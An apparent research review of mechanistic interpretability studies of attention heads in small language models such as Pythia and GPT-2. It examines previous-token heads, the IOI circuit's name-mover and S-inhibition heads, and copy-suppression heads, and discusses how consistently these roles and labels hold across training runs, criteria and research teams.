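$A_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The score averages $n-1$ weights because the first token has no predecessor. A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly across the current and earlier tokens would score 0.36 on that sentence and 0.14 on one with 20 tokens.

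For each model and checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head. This maximum tended to rise sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all seeds, sizes and checkpoints. In the 14M runs, the timing was nearly the same for every story.

The checkpoints are too far apart to date the rise precisely. Up to step 1,000 they are spaced at roughly doubling intervals, and the later ones in Trott's list are 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The list includes step 1,000 twice, apparently by mistake, so one checkpoint is uncertain. Trott puts the expected onset between steps 512 and 2,000.

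Within those limits, the curves agree closely. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. If two runs each jumped from zero to their final level in one step, and one jumped a single checkpoint earlier than the other, their correlation would be only 0.87. Real curves rise more gradually, so the same difference in timing would lower their correlation less, but an average of 0.99 still suggests that runs of the same size differed little in timing.

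In larger models, attention to the preceding token consistently began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

### Which layers they form in

The position of these heads varied much more. Pythia-14M has six layers, which Trott numbers from one, with four heads in each. Its strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers gave less attention to the preceding token on average, but he judged the overall consistency low.

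*Spectral Probe-Circuits* found the strongest previous-token head in a different layer of each model it examined: L6H9 in a 124-million-parameter model, L3H2 in Pythia 160M and L5H2 in Pythia 410M. It reports that exactly one head in each model is extremely selective for the previous token, and suggests that this reflects a real regularity in the architecture.

The measure may exaggerate how exceptional that head is. Suppose selectivity is the attention to the previous token divided by the average attention to the other positions in a sequence of 256 tokens. A head that gives the previous token 99% of its attention would then score about 25,000, and one that gives it 90% would score about 2,300. Both are plainly previous-token heads, yet the first would look eleven times as selective. The same study counted 9 to 14 previous-token heads among the 30 top-ranked heads of each model.

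### How a maximum hides a change of head

Trott measures timing by the highest score in the network, regardless of which head achieves it. Suppose one head in layer 3 scores 0.8 and another in layer 4 scores 0.3. The maximum would still be 0.8 if a second training run reversed the two scores, or if the heads exchanged scores during a single run. The stable curve therefore shows that a model reliably develops at least one strong previous-token head, but not that any particular head persists.

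Heads seem to take over from one another during training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, removed two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M at successive checkpoints and measured how well the model distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing the first head did more harm early in training, and removing the second did more harm later. They call this "passing the baton".

The maximum score also tends to increase with the number of heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384. If every head had an independent 1% chance of reaching a given high score, at least one would reach it in 21% of the smaller models and 98% of the larger ones. The higher maximum in larger models could therefore come partly from having more heads, even if no individual head were more likely to specialise.

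### A second measure changes the positions

In a footnote, Trott reports repeating the analysis with another measure, the ratio of a head's average attention to the preceding token to its average attention to the current token. At the end of training, the two measures correlated at 0.68 or higher in every model. The ratio gave qualitatively the same results on timing but not on position.

A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half the variance in one measure unexplained by the other, so the two can easily disagree about which head is strongest. For example, head A might give 0.60 of its attention to the preceding token and 0.30 to the current one, while head B gives 0.40 and 0.02. Head A then scores higher on average attention to the preceding token, but head B has the higher ratio of preceding-token to current-token attention, at 20 compared with 2. If both heads form around step 1,000,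 the two measures give the same timing, but if the heads are in different layers, the measures place the previous-token head in different layers.

Trott preferred average attention because it needs no arbitrary baseline and is easy to interpret as a proportion. These are good reasons, but they don't make the other measure wrong. The finding that the heads form in layer 3 or 4 depends on one definition of the head, so it is less well supported than the finding about timing.

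### Attention patterns and functions

Trott describes the measure as "purely behavioral". It records where a head attends. Establishing what the head contributes to the model's predictions would require an intervention.

A head's attention pattern can suggest the wrong function. In Rivière and Trott's study, one head that seemed to resolve ambiguity mainly attended to the previous token. In the original sentences, a modifier settled the meaning of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and always came immediately before it. The second head of layer 3 gave the modifier an average of 0.76 of its attention from the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while the first head of layer 3 still attended to "friendly".

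The second head follows a simple positional rule, but it still helped the model resolve ambiguity. Rivière and Trott set the query and key weights of the two heads to zero, separately and together, and did the same to two other heads in the layer for comparison. They scored the model by how well its representations predicted human judgements of word meaning. Disabling the chosen heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than disabling the other two.

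Rivière and Trott also examined the nine other runs of Pythia-14M. Attention to the modifier changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest. This closely resembles Trott's result but does not independently confirm it, because the runs are the same and any strong previous-token head would score well on these sentences.

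### Objections to the search for correspondences

Trott largely accepts the objection that function alone decides whether two circuits are the same. Function is probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence, though the other kinds add confidence and help describe differences. The experiment therefore has a gap, because it tested timing and position but not function.

Another objection is that previous-token heads are too simple, and runs of one model family too similar, to reveal much about generalisation. Trott replies that the study was meant as a lower bound, since researchers who can't find correspondences here have little hope of finding them elsewhere. That argument is sound, but success with the easiest case doesn't imply success with more complicated circuits, and the heads' position was inconsistent across runs even here.

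Other critics might question the need for a theory of generalisation. Trott concedes that researchers who want to understand one important model don't need its heads to match those of another, but the field generally aims for findings that apply across models. Even if automated tools could one day analyse every new model from scratch, Trott argues, researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results, and being able to predict which models are alike would itself be a sign of progress.

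This kind of study is also difficult in practice because most developers release neither repeated runs nor checkpoints. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models. But some questions need less data, such as those about position, which can be studied without checkpoints.

### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads across runs without first giving them roles. They trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times and the largest, which had 12 layers, five times. They compared each head's attention weights in one run with those of every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity averaged over a set of prompts. They then took each head's highest similarity and averaged it over the other runs.

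In a model with eight layers, the average best match was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, though less consistently in the middle layers. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from its other updates, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed the models' prediction error.

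A similarity of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated patterns overlap. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, a perfect previous-token head and a head with uniform attention have a cosine similarity of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but some of that fall may come from how similarity is calculated. The cosine similarity between a perfect previous-token head and one that attends equally to all available tokens is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Matching each head with its most similar head in another run also raises the scores, especially since several heads can share the same match. Comparing scores between layers is more informative than looking at their absolute values.

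### One task carried by different numbers of heads

Interventions reveal larger differences between runs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the IOI task to study the originally released run of Pythia-160M and nine others from different seeds. They replaced the outputs of selected heads at the final token with outputs from a prompt with a different answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer in more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

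All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. A cut-off can turn a small difference into a different count, but the best single head switched the answer in 99.4% of prompt pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another.

The arrangement also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Previous-token heads may form on a regular schedule in Pythia-160M, but that regularity doesn't extend to the number of heads that carry the answer to an IOI sentence.

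### Testing whether two models share an algorithm

Two models could still follow the same algorithm while dividing the work differently among their heads. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test for this without first working out the algorithm. They call a description of a model's algorithm an interpretation, and any model that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. An approximate version requires every implementation of each to be close to some implementation of the other.

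Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect the task, and alter them to produce variants that should still follow the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure how well a linear transformation converts the internal representations of one variant into those of another.
3. Add a point if the first model's variants are at least as similar to each other as to the second model's variant. Repeat with the models' roles reversed.
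4. After $n$ rounds with a total of $s$ points, compute the congruity, $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the models can't be told apart by their representations, each comparison is like a coin toss, so the average is one point per round and the congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, the average is two points and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Models with the same solution had high congruity with one another. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions but 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

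Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier circuit studies, including *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), had found that circuits were similar across sizes within each family but differed between the families. The congruity scores matched this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They suggest that researchers could therefore study Pythia-160M to learn how Pythia-2.8B does the task.

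The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from the number task. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different data, so their representations could differ even if their algorithms were the same. The score also doesn't identify the algorithm, and its level of detail depends on which components the researcher alters. If the description is only "gives the right name", every accurate model implements it and the comparison is trivial. The ten Pythia-160M runs would make a better test, because they share an architecture and a training set but need between one and five heads to carry the answer.

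## Name-mover heads, relabelled by later teams

Wang and colleagues made the first list of the heads GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task. Later teams have kept most of the role names but changed which heads they apply to. The lists all describe the same 144 heads, because GPT-2 small is a single set of weights. Training runs of Pythia-160M, by contrast, differ in how many heads carry the answer to an IOI sentence.

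### The circuit on one sentence

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", five of the classes produce the answer in four steps:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0) attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
2. At "went", two previous-token heads (L2H2 and L4H11) record that the token before was "John". At the second "John", four induction heads (L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9) match this record and attend to "went". Their output serves here as a further sign that "John" has occurred before, and where.
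3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, with S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy these signals forward. The signals enter the name movers' queries and reduce their attention to "John".
4. Also at "to", three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Of the other ten heads, two are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight are backup name movers, which contribute little until a researcher removes the name movers.

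Wang and colleagues tested the third step by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence gave the wrong position for the first "John", the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. When only the identity of the repeated name was wrong, the difference fell to 1.77. The heads mostly transmit where the repeated name is, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

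If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

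### Selecting heads by path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They measured each head's direct effect on the answer by path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Do the same with a copy of the sentence that contains three unrelated names.
3. Run the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the copy and all other heads fixed at their saved outputs. Let the MLPs compute as usual, and save the final residual stream.
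4. Compute the logits from that residual stream and record how far the logit difference has moved.

Fixing the other heads blocks every path that passes through them, so the change in step 4 is the head's effect on the output, either direct or through MLPs. The three name movers were the heads whose replacement lowered the logit difference most.

To find the heads that control the name movers, Wang and colleagues saved the name movers' queries in step 3 instead of the final residual stream, and inserted them in another run. Four heads had a large effect through these queries, and Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' values identified L0H1, L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9. Patching their keys added L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, whose attention patterns were less clear. Wang and colleagues called these three heads "fuzzy" members of their classes. Finally, patching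 the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

Researchers therefore included a head in the circuit because of its effect on IOI sentences, then named its class based on where the head attends and what it writes.

### The name copy score

The name movers' strong attention to "Mary" led Wang and colleagues to propose that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Since that observation prompted the hypothesis, it can't also count as a test of it.

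One test measured the correlation between a head's attention to a name and how strongly its output favours that name. The correlation was high, and selecting heads for their direct effect would not have produced this result by itself. A head selected that way must favour "Mary" over "John" on average, but its output need not depend on how much it attends to either name.

The name copy score tests the weights:

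1. Take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives the head's output if it paid full attention to that position.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get logits.
4. Count a success if the same name is among the five highest logits in the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

The score is the percentage of successes over 1,000 samples. Each name mover scored above 95%, and an average head scored below 20%. The high scores are good evidence of copying because, for example, a head that raised the logit difference by attending to "John" and lowering that name's logit would have scored close to zero.

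The comparison with an average head is weaker evidence that the name movers are unusual. If 20 of the 144 heads scored 100% and the other 124 scored 5%, the average would be only 18%. This didn't matter for Wang and colleagues' argument, because they needed only to confirm the role of heads they had already selected, but it does matter for anyone who uses the score to find name movers.

### Backup name movers

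Every class in the circuit has several heads, so Wang and colleagues wondered if they had missed any name movers. The model still did well after they removed the three they had found. When they repeated the path patching with those three removed, other heads now had large direct effects. Among the heads with no other role, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

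Four of the eight heads, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 prefers the first "John" and copies it. L9H7 attends to the second "John". According to the paper's main text, it copies "John", but according to the appendix, it writes in the opposite direction, which would lower John's logit. "Backup name mover" is therefore a label for heads that gain influence after a particular removal, whether or not they behave like name movers.

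The backups don't account for the whole recovery. After the removal, the negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, L10H7, helped. Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so would favor models with spare components.

Whether the backups belong in the circuit depends on the test. Wang and colleagues first tested the circuit alone, replacing every other head's output with its average. The full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the three fuzzy heads, came within 0.1, so the backups are unnecessary by this test.

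Wang and colleagues then tested whether removing heads affects the circuit and the model in the same way. When they removed a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, the model still did well but the smaller circuit did much worse. The full circuit matched the model closely on this test, but it failed a harder one, in which they searched for heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model diverge. The gap between them then reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

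A third standard required that removing each head make a difference of at least 1% once some set of other heads had been removed. The backups L9H0 and L11H9 barely qualified, because removing either one changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The name mover L9H6 qualified even though removing it after L9H9 and L10H0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This was possible because the standard considers only the size of a change.

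### The same role in GPT-2 medium and Pythia

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They found a small set with direct effects on the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the full analysis in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found all the main classes there. Their mover heads include L15H14, L16H15, L17H4, L18H5 and L19H15. The match was not exact because the negative mover in this model, L19H1, attends only to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model answer correctly.

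Merullo and colleagues dropped "name" from "name mover" because the heads also move colours. In their second task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's colour. The circuits for the two tasks together contain 32 heads and share 25 of them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.04. Most of the important movers are the same in both tasks, although L18H5 matters more for names and L15H14 for colours.

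GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were failing to rule out the wrong colours. When they forced three inhibition heads and L19H1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The movers' attention to the wrong colours also fell, as the IOI circuit predicts. This result supports the roles more strongly than the overlap does, because Merullo and colleagues used their understanding of one task to predict how an intervention would affect another. The result also shows that "name mover" was too narrow a description of what the heads do.

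In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for IOI and other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits fluctuated in size, and different heads could take over a function while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A list of name movers in Pythia therefore applies to only one checkpoint.

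### Reading roles from weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the idea behind the name copy score into a general method called MAPS. They wrote down 20 relations as lists of word pairs, such as France and Paris for country to capital, or a name paired with itself for name copying. For each head, they built the table of how every input token changes every logit. A head's score for a relation $R$ is

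$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ in } R \text{ with } t \text{ among the top } k \text{ outputs for } s}{\text{number of pairs in } R}$$

They said a head implements a relation if it scores at least 15%. For name copying in GPT-2 models, $k$ is 1 and the list has 132 names, so a head qualifies if its top output matches the input name for at least 20 of them. Wang and colleagues' test was easier to pass for each name, since the name only had to be among the top five outputs, but their name movers passed it for nearly every name.

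Trained heads pass the 15% cut-off far more often than random matrices do. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices with similar entries. In the other five models Elhelo and Geva tested this way, no random matrix passed. But a head that copies 15% of names may mainly do something else.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three name movers. It also classified 21 other heads as name copiers, of which six are backup name movers and 15 have no role in the IOI circuit. In the main text, Elhelo and Geva instead give 25 additional heads for "similar operations" and don't explain the difference. To check whether the 15 heads copy names, they gave the model a short prompt that ended in a name and restricted each head's attention to that name. The heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores.

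Whether such a head copies in practice depends on where it attends. L8H11, which has a weight score of 0.88, copied only 23% of names after "This is a document about", but 92% in a prompt that listed names and repeated each one. It is better read as a head that can copy names but does little copying in IOI sentences than as a name mover that Wang and colleagues overlooked.

In GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva classed all of Merullo and colleagues' mover heads as name copiers. They left five heads out of this count because the earlier paper labels them in a figure without explanation. MAPS found 31 more name-copying heads. Many of the mover heads also map countries to their capitals or languages, or a year to the next one. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and negative name movers also implement many other relations. The label "name mover" describes what these heads did on the task that Wang and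 colleagues studied.

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the scores predict behaviour by removing the heads that scored highest for name copying and then asking models to repeat a name. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Heads above the 15% cut-off | Heads removed | Intact | Top heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 133 | 76 | 0 | 65 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 143 | 100 | 3 | 99 |
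| Pythia 12B | 23 | 150 | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 70 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 205 | 99 | 5 | 100 |

The ranking clearly picks out heads that matter. The experiment is a much weaker test of the cut-off, because it removed far more heads than the cut-off selects. In Llama-3.1 8B, it removed 70 heads, but only three count as name copiers. Removing only those three would have tested whether the label fits them better than it fits the heads ranked below them.

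### New members for three classes

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) needed labelled heads in GPT-2 small to test a new measure in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They kept Wang and colleagues' labels for the name movers, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads. They revised the lists for three other classes after recomputing attention scores on 100 random tokens repeated once.

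| Class | Wang and colleagues | Yamagiwa and colleagues | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | L0H1, L0H5, L3H0 | 0.50 |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | L2H2, L2H5, L2H9, L3H2, L3H6, L3H7, L3H8, L4H11, L5H6, L6H8 | 0.20 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | L5H0, L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 0.25 |

L0H5 has the highest duplicate-token score in the model, at 0.703, and L0H10 is not in the top ten. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. The two teams disagree about the label because they used different criteria. Wang and colleagues included L0H10 in the circuit because of its effect on IOI sentences, and it attends to an earlier copy of the current token when that token is a name. A test on random tokens would hardly reveal this, because few of them are names. L0H5 detects repeated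 tokens of any kind, but Wang and colleagues' path patching did not single it out as important for the task. If "duplicate-token head" means a head that detects repetition in general, the label fits L0H5 better, but there is a stronger case for including L0H10 in the IOI circuit.

The additions to the other two classes depend on a rank cut-off. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads for each class and gave the label to those that didn't already have one. The previous-token scores in the top ten run from 0.988 for L4H11 to 0.330 for L3H6, yet both heads get the same label. In the induction ranking, five heads score above 0.84 and the sixth scores 0.474.

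Yamagiwa and colleagues did not relabel heads that already had a label. They labelled L5H0 an induction head with an induction score of 0.425, but L9H9 and L9H6 remained name movers despite higher scores of 0.458 and 0.437. If they had assigned the induction labels first, both name movers would have been labelled induction heads. They acknowledge that many heads have several functions and that one label per head is a simplification.

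Even the labels they meant to copy differ slightly from Wang and colleagues'. Their list of backup heads has L11H3 where the 2022 version of Wang and colleagues' paper has L9H0. They also credit Wang and colleagues with labelling L2H9 a previous-token head, but the 2022 version does not list it as one. They cite the 2023 conference version, which may differ.

### The projection kernel and the composition score

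Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted to test the projection kernel, a measure that compares the directions two heads use. In GPT-2 small, a head writes to only 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from 64. If an earlier head writes to dimensions that a later head's queries read, the earlier head can influence where the later one attends.

Two 64-dimensional spaces have 64 principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among the directions at right angles to those already used. The projection kernel is

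$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The score is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If they share ten directions and are otherwise at right angles, it is 10. For two random spaces, it averages about $64^2/768$, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues' composition score also measures whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes, but it gives more weight to directions in which the heads' matrices are strong. Suppose two heads each use two directions and have one in common. The projection kernel is 1 however strongly the heads use the shared direction. If both heads have a strength of 10 in the shared direction and 1 in the other, the composition score is 100/101, or 0.99. If the strengths are swapped, the score is 1/101, or 0.01.

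Neither measure is always better. A single strong direction can dominate the composition score and hide a broad overlap, but the projection kernel can give a high score to an overlap that the heads hardly use. The composition score for a link to a later head's queries also includes that head's key weights and the earlier head's value weights, which the projection kernel leaves out.

In GPT-2 small, some of the highest projection kernel scores are between the S-inhibition head L8H10 and the queries of the name mover L9H6 and the backups L10H1 and L10H6. This supports Wang and colleagues' third step with a measurement that uses no IOI sentences. Other links they reported, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads, score low and are not among the top 30 for keys.

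Yamagiwa and colleagues then ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out the 36 labelled heads. They summarised precision and recall in one number, averaged over links to queries, keys and values. The projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since 36 of the 144 heads have labels, choosing heads at random would give a precision of 0.25, so the composition score barely improved on chance. For links to values alone, three other similarity measures scored higher than the projection kernel.

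They repeated the comparison on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using IOI head classes from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. The projection kernel again scored higher, at 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen.

These results depend on the quality of the labels. Yamagiwa and colleagues assigned 12 of the 36 labels in GPT-2 small themselves, and the test treats every unlabelled head as a mistake, even if it has a real connection that matters for some other task. By MAPS's criterion, 15 heads outside the original IOI circuit copy names. A measure that linked them to the name movers could be right about the weights and still get a lower score.

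| Team | Model | Heads and role | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Name movers: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Large direct effect on the answer, then tests of copying |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Backup name movers: L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Direct effect above 2% once the name movers are gone |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Movers: L15H14, L16H15, L17H4, L18H5, L19H15 and others | Large direct effect on the answer, for names and for colours |
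| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Heads that change during training | Function in circuits at successive checkpoints |
| Elhelo and Geva | GPT-2 small | Name copiers: the 3 name movers, 6 backups and 15 others | Weights put the name first for at least 15% of names |
| Elhelo and Geva | GPT-2 medium | Name copiers: the movers and 31 others | Same as for GPT-2 small |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | GPT-2 small | L0H5 replaces L0H10 as a duplicate-token head; 10 previous-token and 6 induction heads | Attention on repeated random tokens, with existing labels taking priority |

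## Copy-suppression heads, found under two names

The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the correct name and so make GPT-2 small worse at the task. When Wang and colleagues removed either head's direct effect by path patching, the correct name's lead over the repeated one grew.

They checked the label by reversing the sign of each head's OV matrix and recomputing the name copy score. The names a head suppresses most then rank highest. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

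Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that work against the right answer because they help the model "hedge", since confident mistakes are penalized heavily during training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a more general role for L10H7. They argued that on ordinary text it lowers the logit of any token that the model is already predicting and that occurs earlier in the text. Such a prediction is often a mistake, but in an IOI sentence the copied name is correct.

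### From a prediction to its suppression

McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. At "and", the head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary". L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer.

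To see whether copy suppression happens in ordinary text, they replaced L10H7's output with its average on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if an earlier token was among the ten most likely next tokens at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. They checked the first condition with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. In one of these, the text described Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", and after "easy-to-guess Adobe" the head lowered the logit for another "Adobe".

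The same description covers heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed in larger models, which find a repeated pattern, as induction heads do, but lower the logit of the token that would complete it. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. L10H7 had the strongest anti-induction effect of any head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, and the strongest suppression on IOI sentences. The label "negative name mover" was therefore too narrow, because the head's suppression is not specific to names.

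### What the weight tables show

The OV table provides a test of the third step. If a head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's effect on its own logit should be among the most negative entries in its column. McDougall and colleagues built the table from each token's vector after the first MLP, because GPT-2 small relies more on that vector than on the raw embedding. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own entry was among the ten most negative of about 50,000, compared with 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%.

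Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "their" and "the". One "of" hardly makes another more likely, so copying it would do little to improve a model's predictions, and there is little copying to suppress. The table also predicts L10H7's behavior on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

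Elhelo and Geva reached the same result, but only for names, with their weight-based method, MAPS. It classifies both L10H7 and L11H10 as suppressing the names they read.

For the second step, the query should represent a predicted token and the key a token in the text. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and the vectors after the first MLP as keys. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's query matched its own key better than any other key.

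Repeating the test with different inputs shows that L10H7 responds more to predicted tokens than to current ones. The repeat was needed because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely looks for copies of the *current* token might also pass the original test. The repeat used the vectors after the first MLP as both queries and keys. Tokens then matched themselves much less well in L10H7, whereas a duplicate-token head showed the opposite pattern.

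The head's weights provide no criterion for the first step, because other components make the prediction. The two tables show what L10H7 would do with idealised inputs, but they don't show how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

A head can fit a label in many examples and still do something else at most positions. Suppose a head suppressed copies at 5% of positions and changed verb tenses at the other 95%. Someone who looked only at that 5% would find that the copy-suppression label fitted perfectly, and the OV and QK tables might also match it.

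McDougall and colleagues therefore tested the label against L10H7's whole direct effect on the output. They kept only the part that copy suppression describes, as follows:

1. Split the head's output at each position into the contributions of the earlier tokens it attends to.
2. Keep the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens. Replace the others with averages.
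3. Within each contribution that remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

After "All's fair in love and", the head may still lower the logit of "love" by attending to "love", but it cannot affect other words through the discarded directions.

They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They compared this with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average:

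$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

The bars denote averages over OpenWebText. If the head only suppressed copies, the score would be 100%. For the imaginary head that also changes tenses, losing the tense changes would lower the score even if all the copy suppression remained.

L10H7 scored 76.9%. The table shows how the result changes when the test keeps more of the head or uses another measure.

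| Version of the test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Restriction on what the head writes only | 81.1% |
| Restriction on which tokens it reads only | 95.2% |
| Both, in the 1% of cases where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Both, average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, average size of the change in loss | 45% |

The 45% is much lower because it is based only on the size of each change, so helpful and harmful changes can't cancel out. L10H7 harms the prediction almost as often as it helps. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to the many cases where the head has little effect.

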